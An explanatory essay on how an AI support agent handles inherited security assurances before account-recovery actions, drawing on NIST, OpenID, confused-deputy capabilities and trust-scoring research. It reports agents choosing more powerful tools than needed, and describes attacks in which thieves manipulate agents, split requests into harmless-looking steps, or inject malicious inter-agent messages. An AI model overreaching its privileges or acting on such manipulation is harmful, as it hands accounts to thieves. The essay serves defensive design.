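An agent needs more than a general statement from the business before it changes a user's email address. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent gain wider access only through explicit authorisation, not by inheriting it from broad permissions set at deployment. The agent can't tell from "All users are verified" what the business verified or whether it had recovery requests in mind. A business with a strong login check can easily be more specific, for example by stating that every user has just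 confirmed a code on a registered phone and may change their contact details.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, an essay on the rules that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, describes a related problem with users who claim to be nurses. People discover which claims work and tell others, so in the long run the model can believe such a claim only if it comes with signals that are hard to fake. The essay recommends a decision rule that works even if users largely know it. A rule that lets anyone who reaches the chat change the email address fails that test, as the Instagram hackers showed when they shared their method.

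### Why reliance should fall as harm and irreversibility rise

In these cases, the better policy depends on what happens if the agent is wrong. Suppose a wrongly approved change does harm $H$ if it stands. The service has a chance $q$ of discovering and reversing it in time, at a cost of $k$. The expected loss from a wrong approval is then

$$L = (1-q)H + qk$$

Let $p$ be the chance of attack, $L$ the loss if one occurs, and $c$ the cost of an extra check, including business lost from honest customers it drives away. The agent should rely on the earlier checks when $pL < c$. This is the same threshold as before, except that $L$ now depends on whether anyone can undo the loss.

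In the earlier example, a $1 check was worthwhile because skipping it cost an average of $1.68 per request (a 0.56% chance of attack times a $300 loss). If the service can reverse 90% of wrong changes for $10 each, $L$ falls to $39 and the average cost of skipping the check falls to about 22 cents. That is less than the $1 check, so the agent can reasonably rely on the same evidence that was too weak before.

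Changing an email address gives the thief control of the account and makes $q$ smaller, because future warnings go to the thief. Changing a notification setting usually does less harm and is easier to undo, although a thief might use it to silence security alerts.

Harm also includes what other people can do after the agent acts. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may have no access to sensitive data but still be able to approve someone else's access. For example, a support agent that can't read a customer's messages can give a thief access to all of them by changing the address on the account.

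*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) likewise argues that useful agents need authority that can change, but more consequential changes need different treatment. It also gives a reason not to rely on the agent alone to assess harm. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. A business can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which actions are hard to undo.

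An attacker may still try to split a harmful request into steps that each look minor. For example, a thief could ask the agent to add a second email address, make it the main one the next day, and remove the original a week later. Each step looks easy to reverse, but together they take the account away from its owner. So the agent, or whatever system limits it, has to assess the combined harm of the changes, including those made in earlier conversations.

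## What to verify again, and who should enforce it

An agent can't re-examine everything it inherits, and for most requests it doesn't need to. Before an action that could do serious harm, it can work through five steps:

1. Name the harm. What would a thief gain from this action, and could the service undo it?
2. List the inherited assurances that the action depends on, including any that nobody has stated.
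3. Find out who issued each one, when, about what, and from which inputs.
4. Drop any assurance whose inputs the requester could have supplied.
5. If the remaining evidence is too weak for the harm, get fresh proof by a separate route, delay the action, or hand the request to a person.

Ignoring an assurance is cruder than giving it less weight, but an agent in the middle of a chat seldom knows how often attackers fake a signal, which it would need to know to set the weight. The agent should not count a location match as a reason to approve, but it should still treat a mismatch as a useful warning.

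### The recovery request, step by step

If the agent wrongly grants the request "I am locked out, change my email address", the owner loses the account and the service sends its later warnings to the thief. The table applies steps 2 to 4 to what the agent might have inherited.

| What the agent has | Issuer and time | Input | Could the requester have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Location: familiar" | Location lookup, when the chat opened | IP address | Yes, with a rented home connection |
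| "Device: recognised" | Device check, when the chat opened | Browser details and cookies | Yes, with a stolen profile |
| "Risk: low" | Risk score, at about the same time | Probably both of the above, and others the agent can't see | Largely |
| "All users are verified" | The operator, before the request existed | Unknown | Unclear |
| The function for changing addresses is available | Nobody | None | There is no check to fool |
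| A correct code from the new address | Mailbox check, during the chat | An address the requester typed | Yes |

Nothing in the table shows that this person owns the account, so the agent has to go to step 5. Entering a code sent to the phone number already on the account would be evidence of ownership, because the service takes that number from its own records.

### NIST's rules for returning an account

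NIST recognises four general ways to recover an account.

| Method | How it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The owner receives a code in advance and keeps it offline | At least 64 random bits, and it works once |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends a code to a recovery address on the account | At least six digits. It lasts 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post in the contiguous US (30 elsewhere) |
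| Recovery contact | The service sends the code to someone the owner named in advance | As for issued codes, with up to 24 extra hours |
| Repeated identity proofing | The person repeats the necessary parts of the original identity check | The service must have checked their identity before |

One code is enough for an account whose owner never went through an identity check. Accounts at the middle assurance level need the stronger combinations described earlier, such as two codes obtained by different methods. The same rules apply at the top level unless the owner also passed the strictest identity check. If the owner did pass it, the person must match a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint, that the service collected in a supervised, in-person session.

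The person can choose which recovery address receives a code, but only from addresses the service has already confirmed. The service confirms an address by sending it a code, as Instagram's tool did with the attacker's address, but this shows only that the address works.

NIST doesn't count a forgotten password as account recovery if the person can still log in another way, so a good first question for the agent is whether the customer has another working login method. NIST also treats recovery and changing a contact address separately. The person regains access, sets up a new login method, and can then log in and update the address. An agent that recovers the account and changes the address in one step skips that login.

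Services may use other methods, such as having the user deal with a representative, but only after a documented risk analysis. An AI agent that returned accounts on its own judgement would presumably need such an analysis too.

These rules would shut out many owners. In Google's data, only 22% of owners trying to recover an account passed a check that sent a code to their backup email address, so a rule that also required a texted code would let through at most 22%. NIST wrote the guidelines for US government services, and a social network may reasonably choose a looser rule for a low-value account.

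### Notice and delay

NIST's rules require the service to send a warning to every non-postal notification address on the account after each recovery. The warning must explain how to dispute the recovery. If the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter. Otherwise, a thief who controlled that address would receive both the code and the only warning.

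A warning works best with a waiting period, because otherwise the thief may empty the account before the owner reads it. Suppose the service catches 20% of wrong changes in time if it acts at once, and 80% if it warns the old address and waits three days. If each theft costs $300 and each reversal $10, the average loss from a wrong approval falls from $242 to $68. At the 0.56% chance of attack used earlier, the delay saves about 97 cents per request.

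Most locked-out owners would probably pay more than that to avoid waiting three days. Delay therefore makes the most sense for valuable accounts, or for people who can't offer better proof. It can also backfire if the thief receives the warning, as in the earlier case of the hijacked account.

### Assurances that software can check

Step 3 is difficult when the agent sees only "verified: yes". A more useful record would state that at 14:02 the holder of account 123 confirmed a code sent to the phone on file, to approve changing the email address to a specific new one. It would also state that the record expires at 14:12. The issuer would sign the record, and the receiving software would reject it after that time or for any other account or action. This prevents someone from reusing a check meant for a delivery query to take over an account.

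Many agents instead hold an access token, which lets software act for a user after login. NIST forbids services from treating the token alone as evidence that the user is present, because it can remain valid long after the user has left. NIST also requires services to end a session after a set total time or period of inactivity, unless the user proves their identity again.

Even a precise record doesn't cover what happened after it was issued. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, approved three standards to deal with this problem (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The Shared Signals Framework lets one service send security updates to another, and two companion standards define the messages. The foundation explains that sessions often last days or weeks, and that services relying on another company's login had no way to receive updates during that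 time.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of message, which report the start, continued use or cancellation of a session, or a change to a login method, a device's compliance, the strength of the user's login, a risk level or a detail in a token. The sample messages name the issuer and intended recipient, and give the times of the event and the message, so the recipient can tell how late the message is. *Security events*, the developer documentation for the US government's Login.gov, requires the sender to sign each message with its private key.

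The companion standard for accounts, *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025), includes messages for when someone starts account recovery, when recovery details change, and when a phone number or email address now belongs to a new person. The last of these would warn our support agent not to send a code there. Users can opt out, but the messages continue for a while after the request so that a hijacker can't stop them immediately.

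Even with these standards, an agent still needs to ask what inputs a risk level was based on. A risk message must give the level as low, medium or high, but including the reason is only recommended. In one sample message, the risk falls from high to low, and the reason given is that the password was found in a data breach. This is probably a mistake in the sample, but software that read only the level would treat the account as safer even though its password had been exposed.

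An agent also can't assume that nothing has changed just because it has received no message. The OpenID Foundation named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters in 2025, and *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) describes the first tests of products against the final standards that October. Another document meant to help products work together was still unfinished in September 2026, when the working group decided to revise it and restart the review, according to *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

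### Why ordinary code should make the final check

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true" story behind the term that SecurityWeek applied to the Instagram flaw. Tymshare, which rented out computer time, had a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Tymshare let the compiler write to a protected directory so it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

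One user entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler acting on behalf of both Tymshare and the user. It should have used Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would not have fixed this, because someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file, and some people might have a legitimate reason to write to that directory.

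He recommends *capabilities*, references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the compiler couldn't overwrite it on their behalf.

A support agent also acts with two parties' authority. It has the service's power to change any account, but it acts for a customer who has the right to change only one. Telling the model to watch for thieves is a little like telling the compiler to watch for suspicious file names. It may help, but the agent can still change accounts that the customer has no right to change.

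A safer password reset function would take no email address as input and would always send the link to the address on file, so neither a persuasive thief nor a model error could redirect it. To change that address, the agent would need a ticket from the recovery system, which would issue one only after enough proof. The ticket would name one account and one new address, expire within minutes and work once. The agent could pass it on but not create or edit it.

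The function that changes the address should verify the ticket itself. If the ticket is missing or expired, or the recovery system is down, the function should refuse the change. This will sometimes delay honest customers, and attackers may try to cause lockouts. NIST accepts a similar risk when a user asks a service to cancel a compromised login method, because failing to cancel it usually does more harm than cancelling it by mistake.

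Ordinary code can be wrong too, as Meta's missing email check showed. But engineers can submit a mismatched address, confirm that the code rejects it, and repeat the test after every update. A model that rejects a thousand such requests may still accept one with different wording.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) also recommends capabilities for AI agents, though Semgrep is a security vendor. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, so the ticket is more than a new name for a permission list. However, if the recovery system issues a ticket to a thief, the ticket will still work.

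### What to leave to the model

The function can verify a ticket but can't detect when a conversation makes no sense. A model might detect that a customer who has lost their phone wants a code sent to it, or that someone who began with a delivery query now wants to change their email address and turn off security alerts. It can prompt the customer to explain the contradiction, describe which kinds of proof would work, and pass the case to a person.

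The model should be able to add requirements but never remove any. A thief who manipulates it then gains nothing, because the function still requires the ticket. A model that flags too many requests could still block honest customers, so a flag should lead to a delay or a review, not a permanent refusal.

Yang and colleagues found that models often noted a conflict in their reasoning and then repeated the false result anyway. The service should therefore give the model a function that puts a request on hold, and test whether the model uses it when it notices a contradiction.

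### OWASP's guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says it developed the list over more than a year, with input from over 100 researchers, companies and other contributors.

The entry closest to our problem is "Identity and Privilege Abuse". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* adds that it covers confused deputies and changes that happen between a check and the action relying on it. According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP's remedies include permissions limited to one task and a set time, separate identities for agents, and authorisation for every action.

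This advice is good and agrees with Hardy's analysis, but it mainly covers what an agent may do. A fooled location check gives the agent a false belief but no new permission. Another entry covers spoofed messages between agents that don't authenticate each other, but the location check's message is authentic. A third covers people who trust agents too much, whereas here the agent trusts an earlier check too much. A team could address all three entries and still accept "location: familiar" as proof of ownership. Authorising every action would prevent the loss only if the rule for changing an address required better evidence.

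The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, since donated to OWASP (2026), describes hooks in an agent's platform that let separate software enforce safety policies while the agent runs. A hook could reject an address change that has no ticket, but the function should still do its own check, because requests may bypass the hook as they bypassed the middleware check in the Next.js flaw.

### Two ways to score trust automatically

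Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose software that lets an agent keep a permission only while its trust scores are high enough. It scores five things: factual reliability, behaviour, keeping to a role, social accountability and institutional governance. In their simulation, a failed test counts three times as much as a passed one, so an agent that passes a share $\rho$ of the tests for one of these settles at a score of

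$$T = \frac{\rho}{\rho + 3(1-\rho)}$$

A 90% pass rate gives a score of 0.75, and a 30% pass rate gives about 0.13. The software then combines the five scores so that the weakest has the most influence. For example, four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 average 0.74, but the simulation's formula gives about 0.13 with equal weights. The software also lowers any score that depends on a weak one.

In one simulation, an agent's factual reliability fell from about 90% to 30% while it stayed agreeable. Across 400 runs, the software withdrew a high-risk permission after an average of 3.1 steps. A system that scored only behaviour would have left the permission in place.

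The simulation involved one agent and no language model, and Nipu and colleagues don't report how often the software would penalise an honest agent. They also assume that every test gives useful information about what it measures, an assumption that fails when an attacker can fake a signal. And 3.1 steps would be too slow for account recovery, where a thief needs only one. The weakest-link rule is still useful, because a familiar location and a recognised laptop shouldn't make up for missing proof of ownership.

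*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai et al., 2025) describes a way to score individual messages between agents using a language model's *attention*, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects its processing. False, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear and badly written messages produced different attention patterns, so the researchers trained a simple statistical model to recognise each type.

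In groups of agents running a small Llama model, the method caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and flagged about 7% to 10% of messages in runs without an attack. On physics questions, it cut the success rate of an attack that makes a group refuse its task from 94.6% to 23.5%. Another attack raised the share of wrong answers to 68%, and the method reduced this to 48%, close to the 43% the group got wrong with the method running and no attack.

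It was least accurate at judging facts, where it caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of sound ones. If 1% of messages are false, it would raise about 36 false alarms for every false message it caught. He and his colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to a second model that can search the web. A web search may help check claims about physics, but it won't show whether a stranger is in the account owner's city. "Location: familiar" is also relevant, clear and grammatical, so the other five scores give no reason to flag it.

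The paper also discusses attackers who know about the method, but doesn't test any. It argues that such attackers couldn't see the scores, and that the system would expose an agent that behaves well before turning malicious. The system removes an agent after flagging more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 queries. This rule caught every persistent attacker in the tests, but an agent that lies once, at the decisive moment, would stay far below the limit.

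### Faked faces, faked voices and tired reviewers

Step 4 also applies when a service asks for a selfie, a video or a phone call as fresh proof, because the requester supplies the picture or the sound. If AI tools can imitate the owner, a match shows only that someone produced a convincing likeness. Software that detects faked video adds some evidence, but the service has to measure how well the detector works on current fakes, as with any other signal.

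NIST's recovery contacts are also vulnerable to faked voices. A friend who receives the recovery code has to pass it to the account owner, and may read it out to a caller who sounds like the owner. The friend should hang up and call the owner on a number they already have. Requiring a second code, obtained by another method, limits the damage from one convincing call.

Handing difficult cases to a person works only if that person has time to investigate them. In the earlier example, about 5,700 of 10,000 requests came from owners who failed a texted code. Reviewing all of these at ten minutes each would take the service's staff 950 hours. A team with 400 hours would have about four minutes per case and would probably start approving whatever looked normal. The Uber contractor who gave in to repeated approval requests showed a similar weakness, which NIST calls *authentication fatigue*.

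The service should offer other kinds of proof, or a waiting period, before sending a case to a human reviewer. Reviewers should see the account's history and where each piece of evidence came from. If they see only the agent's summary and the word "verified", they will tend to repeat its mistake. Managers can add test cases with known answers to check whether reviewers still catch fraud on a busy day. When the queue is full, address changes should wait. A reviewer's approval should also go through the recovery system, with a record of the proof they saw, because a person who can change any account on request can be tricked into misusing that access, just as the agent can (the "confused deputy" problem).
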